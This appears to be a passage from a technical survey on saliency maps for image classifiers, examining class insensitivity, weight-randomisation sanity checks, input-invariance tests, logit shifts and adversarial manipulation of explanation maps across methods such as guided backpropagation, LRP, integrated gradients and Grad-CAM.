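The theorem is about random networks. Nie and colleagues give a looser argument for trained ones. Trained filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later layers remove more of the background. The result is a partial copy of the image that looks like a clean line drawing. To explain why the drawing is the same for every class, they point out that the weights leading into two neurons of VGG-16's first fully connected layer have very similar histograms. They infer that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for any neuron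 in that layer, so the choice of class makes little difference. That inference is weak because two sets of weights can have identical histograms but have their large values in different places.

Their experiments are better evidence. They made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the pictures from guided backpropagation and DeConvNet stayed almost the same. Methods that mostly copy the image would be expected to behave this way, since the image had hardly changed.

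### The dispute over the plain gradient map

Nie and colleagues describe the gradient map as very sensitive to the class, and cite Mahendran and Vedaldi among those who had observed this before. But Mahendran and Vedaldi had described the maps from all three methods, including the gradient map, as barely changing with the neuron being explained. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, also read the 2016 result as covering all three.

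Much of the conflict seems to come from what counts as a change. Nie and colleagues picked two random classes for each of 10,000 images and computed the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the gradient map than for guided backpropagation or DeConvNet, but the same was true in a VGG-16 with random weights, whose class scores are meaningless. Two patterns of noise are far apart by this measure, so a large distance doesn't mean that a map shows evidence for a class. Mahendran and Vedaldi looked at fuzzy patches and saw the same area light up each time. A gradient map could easily keep its bright area while the speckle inside it changes, in which case both descriptions would be accurate.

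*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) gives another example, using a photograph of a dog and a cat. SmoothGrad, which averages away some of the speckle, was more sensitive to the choice of class than some other methods, but its map for the cat class still highlighted both animals.

Correlations give a more balanced picture than distances. Rebuffi and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images and compared the maps for the classes that VGG-16 considered most and least likely. The second map should be uninformative, since the least likely class is almost never in the picture, so a good method should score near zero. Guided backpropagation scored close to 1 at every layer. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, ran a similar test with two networks and two other collections of photographs, and found these average correlations:

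| Method | Correlation between the two maps |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.516 |
| Gradient | 0.461 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 |
| Occlusion | −0.099 |

The gradient map changes with the class far more than the guided backpropagation map does, but the gradient maps for the most and least likely classes still have a lot in common. Integrated gradients is no more sensitive to the class, despite its completeness property.

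The signs of the derivatives matter here, as in the three-pixel network. When Rebuffi and colleagues added up the signed derivatives instead of keeping the largest absolute value, the correlation became negative. They think this happens because the network has learned to treat evidence for one class as evidence against the other.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, as Li and colleagues point out. Random noise would pass it easily.

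### Similar classes and newer networks

Grad-CAM's near-zero score is reassuring, but the least likely class is an easy comparison. A user is more likely to ask why the network chose one plausible label over another. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared maps for the two most likely classes, using images that the network had labelled correctly. They took the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and tested whether the typical overlap was significantly below half. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM failed this test with three of four convolutional networks. It passed with the fourth, DenseNet, but failed there too when computed from a different late layer.

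A possible reason is that Grad-CAM applies the same set of weights at every location. Rebuffi and colleagues note that if the feature maps respond to both cats and dogs, these weights can't separate the two animals. The feature maps must already distinguish the classes, which is why the team got sensible results from Grad-CAM only at the last convolutional layer.

I would not treat every large overlap as an error, though. The top two classes are often two breeds of dog, and a network might well use the same face to score both. Williamson and colleagues built CASE to remove the part of the gradient that a class shares with the classes the network most often confuses it with. CASE passed their test on all four networks. But the evidence that separates two classes need not be the evidence that contributes most to the score of either. When they deleted the brightest 5% of pixels, CASE's choices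 generally reduced the network's confidence about as much as Grad-CAM's did, and on VGG-19 two other methods reduced it more (by 0.154 and 0.147, against 0.132 for CASE).

The problem is worse for attention maps in vision transformers. These networks cut the image into patches and represent each one as a list of numbers, called a token. An extra classification token gathers information from the others, and the attention weights determine how much it takes from each. People often display the weights from the last layer as a map. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, point out that the network computes these weights before the classifier computes any class score. The map is therefore identical for every class.

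Brocki and colleagues' remedy resembles gradient times input, applied to the tokens that enter the last attention layer and summed within each token. On photographs of several objects, its maps separated the classes better than those of seven other methods, and Brocki and colleagues suspect that existing methods are often not sensitive enough to the class. However, their maps explain only the final block and the classifier, so they do not show how the earlier layers formed the tokens.

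There is little evidence on other transformers. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. They measured faithfulness, localisation, robustness, complexity and computational efficiency, but not whether the maps change with the class. One of the 13, attention rollout, multiplies attention weights across all the layers. Its maps were stable but located objects poorly. Its formula contains no class score, so it too gives every class the same map.

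## Maps that survive randomising the network's weights

The experiments so far kept the network fixed and changed the neuron. A map must also depend on the learned weights, so another test is to keep the image and class fixed and change the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of this kind.

### Random weights and random labels

In the cascading test, a program replaces the network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and ending with the one that takes the pixels as input. After each step it recomputes the map and compares it with the original. (The first step resembles Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiment, since a class score with random weights is a random mixture of the neurons below it.) In a variant, the program randomises one layer at a time and leaves the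 others intact.

Adebayo and colleagues ran these tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 steps. They also used two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The convolutional network classified 99.2% of new digits correctly, and the fully connected one 98.7%.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained each small network until it reproduced over 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorising them, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. They then compared each network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

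Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variation and pattern of two maps within small windows. The fourth, HOG, correlates histograms of the edge directions in each map. Identical maps score 1 on all four. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise, and every average was within 0.002 of zero.

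| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, and breaks into separate patches |
| Guided backpropagation | No visible change | Changes, but still covers most of the digit |
| Gradient times input; integrated gradients | Same outline, different signs | Same outline, different signs |

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed its tests, while guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. But the result depends on how similarity is measured. By the structural similarity index (SSIM), Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals after randomisation as guided backpropagation's did.

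Multiplying the gradient by the input explains the last row of the table. For example, if four pixels have values (0, 0, 0.9, 1), the unrelated gradients (3, −2, 1, −1) and (−1, 2, −1, 1) produce the maps (0, 0, 0.9, −1) and (0, 0, −0.9, 1). These maps are exact opposites, but they become identical when only absolute values are shown. On Inception v3, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps, with signs kept, fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began, while the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible through many steps. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also trace the similarity to the multiplication by the input, and found that conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text.

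Part of the resemblance is correct, however. A black pixel contributes nothing to any network's output when measured against a black baseline, so the maps for the trained and randomised networks should both be dark there. But a viewer may mistake the bird's outline for evidence of what the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps that failed to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network. They show that a network can produce the same effect by applying a single random filter, passing the results through ReLUs, and adding up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area of the image, this pattern is the same around every pixel, so the map is flat there and changes only where the image changes.

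### What the argument needs

The case against a map that fails can be written as two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation of a trained network must depend on what the network learned.
2. This map does not depend on what the network learned.
3. So this map does not explain the trained network.

The argument is valid, and even critics of the tests accept its first premise. As Leavitt and Morcos (2020) write in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, saliency methods help people understand networks only if they provide information about the data in relation to the model. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that a map might still reflect the network's architecture even if it does not depend on the weights, but that is a much more modest use.

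The first premise allows the map to sometimes stay the same when the weights change. Two networks with different weights can respond to the same pixels, and faithful maps for them should then look alike. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, because it covers all possible weights and images, and an experiment tests only some of them.

The original evidence that guided backpropagation maps survive randomisation was partly wrong. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code kept the maps identical even when randomisation reached the early layers. With their own code, the maps still didn't change when only the last layer was randomised. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that guided backpropagation maps don't depend on the later layers. This is still a serious flaw, because the last layer determines which class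 the network predicts.

### Why the later layers drop out

Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in most methods that modify backpropagation, and they proved why it happens for one large group of them. A typical example is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which treats the class score as "relevance" and passes it down through the network. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to their positive contributions, and those with negative contributions get nothing. The shares at each layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and the map comes from multiplying these matrices together.

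Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. Here is what happens to relevance that starts entirely on one neuron or entirely on the other:

| Layers passed | Start on the first neuron | Start on the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
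| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Two opposite starting points give nearly the same result after five layers. Each layer mixes its inputs in positive proportions, so the result always lies between (0.70, 0.30) and (0.40, 0.60), and each further layer narrows the range. Geometrically, the possible results form a cone that shrinks towards a single line. The product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form C = cγᵀ. For any starting vector v,

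Cv = (γ·v) c

The vector v, which carries everything from the layers above, now affects only the number γ·v. That number sets the map's sign and overall strength, but software normally rescales maps for display, which removes the strength. Sixt and colleagues proved that v's influence reduces to this one number for any sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit, as long as the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles.

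Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the researchers also measured how far the process gets in practice. They sent pairs of random vectors back from the final layer and computed the cosine similarity of the results. In a network of only six layers, the median similarity for the LRP version above exceeded 0.999999. On VGG-16 and on ResNet-50, a deeper ImageNet classifier, nearly all the modified methods reached at least 0.99. The SSIM between their maps for the correct class and for a random class was very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods.

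PatternAttribution also failed, although Kindermans and colleagues designed it to correct the gradient map's treatment of noise. When Sixt and colleagues randomised VGG-16's last layer, the method's map kept its shape but switched sign. The theorem does not cover PatternAttribution, because its matrices can have negative entries, so the evidence that it fails comes only from measurements with a single set of patterns. The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation either, because that method applies a ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps stay the same after randomisation because they largely recover the image.

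The only modified method whose maps did not converge was DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes positive and negative contributions back separately. The two can still mix at each layer, because a negative contribution becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT's maps converged too, which is strong evidence for their explanation. Ordinary gradients also keep both signs, so they do not have this problem.

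### Whether the task hides the difference

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result may be due to the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network responds to the digit, and a trained network should too. The two networks' maps can therefore be similar even if the method has no fault.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that a random one would react to. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, with only one determining the label, and fine-tuned a network to about 77% accuracy. In their examples, the trained networks' gradient and guided backpropagation maps highlight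 the object that matters for the task, and the random network's maps look clearly different.

Pictures of a single object seem to make the weight-randomisation test insensitive, because even a good method's map has little room to change. Some researchers describe this problem as confounding. That seems less accurate, because Adebayo and colleagues compared the trained and randomised networks on the same image, so a difference between images can't explain the result.

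Results on the new tasks refute the claim that guided backpropagation never reflects training, although the evidence is a handful of pictures with no measure of similarity. They don't refute Sixt and colleagues, because training shapes the early layers as well as the late ones, and a map can follow the early layers while ignoring the rest. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the check, when done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it can't tell methods apart.

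### Whether a faithful map should change much

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomisation tests and blurring tests rank saliency methods differently. Using three ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 photographs, they blurred the 30 patches of each photograph that a method scored highest. Blurring the patches chosen by guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which do badly under randomisation, lowered the network's confidence substantially more than blurring those chosen by the gradient map, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

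One reason for the disagreement lies in the measures of similarity. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh random numbers each time would therefore get a near-perfect score. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for squared differences. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which helps the gradient map look sensitive to the weights. Binder and colleagues (2023) add, in the conference version, that anyone who tunes a method to do well on the test may end up choosing a noisier one.

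The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers ignore a patch of sky, it should stay dark in the map whatever the weights above them, just as it stays dark whichever class the map is for. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights has two equally large groups of inputs, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. Binder and colleagues' formula implies that, when the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, even the class scores can survive. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, the new scores were still clearly correlated with the old ones, and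 the LRP map correctly showed little change.

A network can start giving wrong answers while still responding to the same parts of the picture, so a collapse in accuracy doesn't show that it has stopped using them. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that ImageNet accuracy fell to about 0.001, the level of guessing, after they randomised the first layer, whether they began at the top or the bottom of the network. Whether a network uses part of a picture depends on whether changing that part alters the output, which accuracy doesn't measure.

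These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation. They imply that a faithful map keeps some of its structure, but not that it should be nearly identical for every class. In the three-pixel network, guided backpropagation also gave its highest score to a pixel that neither class used. Its success with blurred patches may come from tracing the edges of the main object. An edge detector might do well for the same reason, so comparing the two would be useful.

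### Repairing the test

Hedström and colleagues tried to fix both problems. Their smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomises the network from the bottom up. Starting at the bottom made every method, including guided backpropagation, look more sensitive. Averaging made the gradient-based methods look less sensitive and hardly affected guided backpropagation, as we would expect from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

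The efficient version drops the comparison of maps. It sorts each map's scores into 100 bins, computes the entropy H of the resulting histogram (a measure of how evenly the scores are spread over the bins), and reports

(H after full randomisation − H before) / H before

A higher value counts as better, on the theory that a random network's explanation should be more disordered. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient map and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. But a histogram does not record where the scores are. If randomisation moved a map's bright region from a dog's face to the sky without changing the scores themselves, the result would be zero, as it would for an unchanged map.

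Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistently each test behaves under small and large disturbances, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across their settings, the original test scored 0.52 to 0.69 and the efficient one 0.55 to 0.74, a modest improvement. The maps from every method they tried changed to some degree with the weights, so every method passed when the test was treated as pass or fail. Binder and colleagues think the test should only be used that way.

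### What a pass is worth

Turning a perfectly faithful map upside down makes it point to the wrong pixels, but the map still depends on the weights exactly as before, so it does just as well on a randomisation test. Passing the test therefore can't show that a map is faithful. It is at most a necessary condition, and only when the randomisation has changed what the network responds to.

Reviewers do not always distinguish passing the weight-randomisation test from being faithful to the network. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the test as a measure of fidelity. Recent papers that apply the test are often more careful. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies the cascading version to Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, and reports that the attributions shrink almost to nothing once randomisation reaches the input layers. The paper treats passing as necessary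 for a trustworthy attribution but not as proof of scientific validity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections to the test and keeps it as a "complementary diagnostic tool".

Test results still depend on the similarity measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, randomising the last three layers of VGG-16 left the maps of one new method, SplitLRP, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99, while SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. The method therefore appears to ignore those layers by the first two measures, but not by SSIM. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and reports HOG similarity and rank correlation, although their proof also applies to rank correlation.

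Smooth maps can look too similar, whereas noise makes maps look too different. The maps (10, 11, 10) and (11, 10, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.997 although their brightest pixels differ, because most of each map is a constant background. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a real example from a vision transformer for medical images. After full randomisation, the network's built-in map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the overlap between their top tenths of patches was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Judged by cosine similarity alone, the map would have failed the randomisation test even though its highlights had moved almost completely.

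*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends modified backpropagation, arguing that its maps show the input information that goes into a decision and are not meant to score each input. This may describe what the maps contain, but information that reaches the lower layers need not affect the class score, and a map that ignores the later layers can't show whether it does. Sarpong and Commey still list failing the sanity checks as the characteristic fault of modified backpropagation rules.

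A more useful test compares the maps with the input as well as with each other. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) computes integrated gradients for a trained weather model and for five versions with random weights, then correlates both sets of maps with the input data. If the trained and random maps resemble each other, these correlations help show whether that is because both copy the input.

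## Maps that change when the prediction does not

In a randomisation test, researchers change the network and look for a change in the map. They can also change something that does not affect the prediction and check that the map stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, call one version of this requirement input invariance. If a transformation of the input leaves the model's predictions unchanged, it should leave the map unchanged too. They found that many methods fail this requirement under a very simple transformation.

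### Shifting the input and the bias together

Take a trained network and add the same fixed image m to every input. The network would normally now give different answers. But a neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b₁, where the constant b₁ is called the bias, and a new bias can cancel the shift:

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

w·(x + m) + b₂ = w·x + w·m + b₁ − w·m = w·x + b₁

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the network's prediction for each picture doesn't change. The gradient doesn't change either, because the weights and the active ReLUs are the same.

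Shifts like this are common when preparing data. One program may store black as 0 and white as 1, while another stores black as −1 and white as 0. The picture is the same, but every pixel value is shifted by m = −1.

Suppose a ReLU neuron takes one pixel as input, with weight w = 2 and bias 0. A mid-grey pixel, x = 0.5, gives an output of 1. Shifting the input by −1 makes the pixel −0.5, and changing the bias to 0 − 2 × (−1) = 2 compensates, so the output is still 2 × (−0.5) + 2 = 1. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input changes from 2 × 0.5 = 1 to 2 × (−0.5) = −1, so a pixel that seemed to raise the output now seems to lower it.

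Kindermans and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits (MNIST), using a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons. It classified 98.3% of digits correctly with either way of storing the pixels. The gradient map, guided backpropagation and PatternNet gave identical pictures for both versions. These methods depend only on the weights or patterns and on which ReLUs were active, and the shift affects none of those. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with whichever method it was averaging. The attribution methods did worse, especially once m varied from pixel to pixel:

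| Method | Every pixel shifted by −1 | Checkered shift | Cat-shaped shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| PatternAttribution | Same | Same | Same |

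The black baseline here is a uniform image set to the lowest pixel value in the data. It changes by the same amount as the data under a uniform shift, but it can't match a patterned shift. When m was a picture of checkered boxes, the boxes showed up in the maps.

For the last column, Kindermans and colleagues started from the map they wanted and worked backwards. If gradient times input is to produce a chosen map s for some image x, then the gradient times (x + m) must equal s, so

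m = s / (∂S/∂x) − x

for each pixel. To give the single neuron a score of 3, for example, choose m = 3/2 − 0.5 = 1. The pixel becomes 1.5, the bias becomes −2, the output is still 1, and gradient times input is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat by hand, used it as s, and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Every attribution method they tried then displayed a cat as part of the explanation for a digit, except PatternAttribution, which relies on covariances and so ignores added constants.

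This test alone is a poor basis for ranking methods. Guided backpropagation passes, although its maps hardly depend on the network's later layers. An edge detector would also pass the uniform shift, because adding the same number to every pixel doesn't move any edges. PatternAttribution has the best record in the table, but it failed Sixt and colleagues' randomisation test.

There are other invariances one could ask for. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes the shift as the input-side analogue of changing a network's parameters without changing what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues had already proposed a requirement of this second kind, implementation invariance, under which two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same map. Guided backpropagation fails it. The functions

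ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₁) + 2 ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂)

are identical, and when both inputs are positive the gradient is (1, 1) for each. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal in the second network and returns (1, 2). Kindermans and colleagues suggest that gradients, too, can differ between such networks, but this can't be right, since a function has the same derivatives however one writes it.

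### Whether the two networks deserve the same map

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the methods whose maps change "incorrectly attribute". This assumes that the two networks should have the same explanation. They give the same answer to the same picture, but they are different functions of their numerical inputs, because 0 represents black in the original network's input and white in the shifted network's.

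The shift affects any method that compares the input with zero. For the single neuron, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives f(0.5) − f(0) = 1 − 0 = 1 before the shift. After the shift, zero represents a white pixel, for which the output is 2, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1. Both scores are correct, because the neuron responds more strongly to grey than to black, and most strongly to white.

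The disagreement goes away if the baseline shifts with the data. Black is now −1, and the score is (−0.5 − (−1)) × 2 = 1, as before. The scores also match for any other shift, including the checkered one and the cat. Shifting both the image x and the baseline x′ by m leaves the difference x − x′ unchanged, and the gradients along the line between them are the same at corresponding points.

This also explains why the cat appears in the map. A zero baseline in the shifted network is equivalent to a baseline of −m in the original one. The map therefore compares the digit with an image that contains the cat, so the cat is part of the difference between the two.

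I read the experiment more as a reason to justify baselines than as proof that integrated gradients gets the attribution wrong. This matters because many image programs subtract the average colour of the training photographs before passing them to the network. A user who then sets the baseline to zero is comparing the photograph with that average colour, perhaps without realising it. Kindermans and colleagues accept that undoing the shift before computing the map would fix many of the methods, but they point out that other transformations would need different corrections. They also worry about data that people can't check by eye. Anyone would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but they could easily miss a similar distortion in the explanation of an audio clip.

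### Choosing a baseline

Changing the baseline can visibly change the map even when the data stays the same. When Kindermans and colleagues changed it for VGG-16, the maps for the same photograph diverged. For this reason, *FRInGe* (2026) warns that the baseline is "not a benign implementation detail". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that each choice of baseline involves an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

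With a black baseline, for example, black represents missing input. Integrated gradients would assign zero attribution to a dog's black nose, however much the network relied on it, and a white baseline would likewise give zero attribution to white fur.

*FRInGe* describes one response, expected gradients, which draws many baselines from a reference distribution, typically the training data, and averages the resulting maps. This method should pass all of Kindermans and colleagues' tests, because the shift moves the training images together with the input. If half the baselines for the single neuron are black and half are white, the score is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, however the program stores the pixels. That score correctly measures how far the pixel moves the output from its average, but it doesn't explain why the neuron is active at all.

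*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) objects to weighting every baseline equally regardless of its relevance to the image, and observes that no rigorous theory identifies the best baseline for an arbitrary input. I doubt such a theory is possible without first saying what the user wants to know. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) even counts an explicit baseline as an advantage, because it makes the question clear. But it adds that an average state used as a baseline may never occur in nature, which can be a problem for a model trained only on states that do.

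### Changing the class scores and keeping the probabilities

Besides a baseline, the user has to choose which output to explain, and the usual choice is the logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that this leaves the map open to arbitrary changes. Add one function g(x) to the logit of every class. The softmax probabilities become

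exp(Sₖ + g) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ + g) = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

because the factor exp(g) appears above and below the line and cancels. The network now gives the same probabilities as before for every possible image. But the gradient of each logit has changed from ∇Sₖ to ∇Sₖ + ∇g, and g can be anything.

Suppose a network with two classes has the logits x₁ and 0, so that the gradient map for the first class is (1, 0). Adding 10x₂ to both logits changes the map to (1, 10). The new map correctly reflects the logit's dependence on x₂, but it makes the second pixel look ten times as important as the first, although that pixel has no effect on either probability. Changing the baseline, which solved the problem with shifted inputs, does not generally work here, because integrated gradients gives the second pixel 10 × (x₂ − x₂′), which is zero only if the pixel equals its baseline value x₂′.

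*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses Grad-CAM and a photograph containing a soccer ball to demonstrate the problem. An alteration to VGG-19 that preserved its probabilities made the maps computed from logits highlight the upper left corner, but did not change the maps computed from probabilities.

The natural reply is to differentiate the probabilities instead. The derivative of a log-probability is

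∂ log pₖ / ∂xᵢ = ∂Sₖ/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂Sⱼ/∂xᵢ

and g drops out because the probabilities add up to 1. The difference between two logits is immune for the same reason. This answers the objection as stated, but a region can now score highly because it counts against other classes. For someone who wants to know why the network chose one label over the others, though, relative evidence seems to be what they are after. A more practical difficulty is that these derivatives are close to zero when the network is nearly certain, so that, as Srinivas and Fleuret note, noise can dominate the map.

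They also show that probabilities offer less protection if the two networks only have to agree approximately. For a single image, the training loss is −log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability given to the correct class. Adding a fine ripple, ε sin(ωx), changes the loss by at most ε but can change its slope by εω. With ε = 0.001 and ω = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while its derivative with respect to a pixel can change by 10.

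Training doesn't prevent an ordinary classifier from containing a strange g, since the loss depends only on the probabilities, though presumably no one puts one there deliberately. Yet the gradient maps of ordinary networks look fairly sensible. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret suggest reading each logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density, which measures how typical an image is of the class. The gradient then shows which changes would make the image more typical. If a network's implied densities happen to resemble the real distribution of images, its gradient maps should look structured.

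To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on small photographs from CIFAR-100. One network had a penalty that pulled its implied densities towards the data, another had a penalty that pushed them away from the data, and a third was penalised for large gradients. They then replaced the pixels that each network's map ranked as least important and measured how well the network still classified the images. The first and third networks did best and the second did worst, as predicted.

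In a further experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret used all the maps to choose which pixels one standard network could do without. Maps from the density-matched and gradient-penalised networks did better than the standard network's own gradient map, which casts doubt on that map as an explanation of the network. It is less clear that density is the reason. The gradient penalty doesn't target density and worked about as well, so smoother functions may explain much of the improvement. Either way, Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid explanations based on logit gradients where possible.

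Hidden changes to a model are a bigger concern when someone has a motive to make them. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain a model by running it on altered copies of an input. Because these copies look unlike real data, someone can train a model to discriminate against real applicants but not on the copies. The explanations then show no sign of the discrimination.

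### Small changes to the image

A map can also change while the network stays exactly as it is. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to a photograph that are too small to see and keep the predicted label but alter the map as much as possible. Their program takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases some measure of the difference between the old map and the new one. It never lets a pixel stray beyond a fixed limit, and it returns the most successful image that still has the original label. (The steps depend on second derivatives, which are zero for a ReLU, so the program substitutes a smooth function during the search and uses the real network to check the result.)

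The attacker can choose how the map changes. Ghorbani and colleagues lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally scored highest, moved the map's centre of mass, or concentrated the scores in a region they chose. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highlights from the truck to a cloud above it. The attacks worked on the gradient map, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

They tested 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. The attacks on the brightest pixels and on the centre of mass did far more damage than random noise, and integrated gradients was the most resistant method. But the result for random noise may matter more to ordinary users, who face no attacker. When each pixel moved up or down at random by 8 brightness levels, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, with any of the three methods.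 The maps' overall shape changed little. Users can therefore put some trust in the general area a map highlights, but little in the ranking of individual pixels.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made maps match any picture they liked. Writing h for the map, h* for the target and F for the network's full output, their program adjusts the image x̃, starting from the original x, to minimise

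‖h(x̃) − h*‖² + γ ‖F(x̃) − F(x)‖²

The first term makes the map more like the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and γ sets the balance between them. In one example, the map for a photograph of a dog was made to look like the map for a photograph of a cat. In another, the map showed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

The attack succeeded on VGG-16 with all six methods tested, using 100 images for each. The predicted label stayed the same for every image, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. Because the attack searches directly for inputs that change the map, it can work even on methods that are stable under other disturbances. PatternAttribution, one of the six, is unaffected by constant shifts. Guided backpropagation, another of the six, produced nearly the same picture when Nie and colleagues altered a photograph to fool the classifier.

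Both of these attacks require access to the network's weights and many steps of computation. *eXIAA* (2025) proposes one that needs neither.

### Why the map is so easy to move

A function of two inputs is enough to show the cause. Let

S = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

which is just the larger of the two inputs. At (1.01, 1) the output is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (1, 1.01) the output is again 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1). Each input has moved by only 0.01, the output hasn't changed, and the map has swapped its bright and dark pixels.

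The points where S equals 1.01 form an L-shape with a sharp corner, and the gradient is always perpendicular to this line. Going round the corner turns it by 90 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in deep networks, where the images with a given output form a surface that bends sharply in many places. They proved that the change in the gradient's direction is at most

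λ × d

where λ is the largest curvature of the surface near the image and d is the distance travelled along it. This bound applies to networks with a smooth activation function, since at the corner of a ReLU the curvature is infinite.

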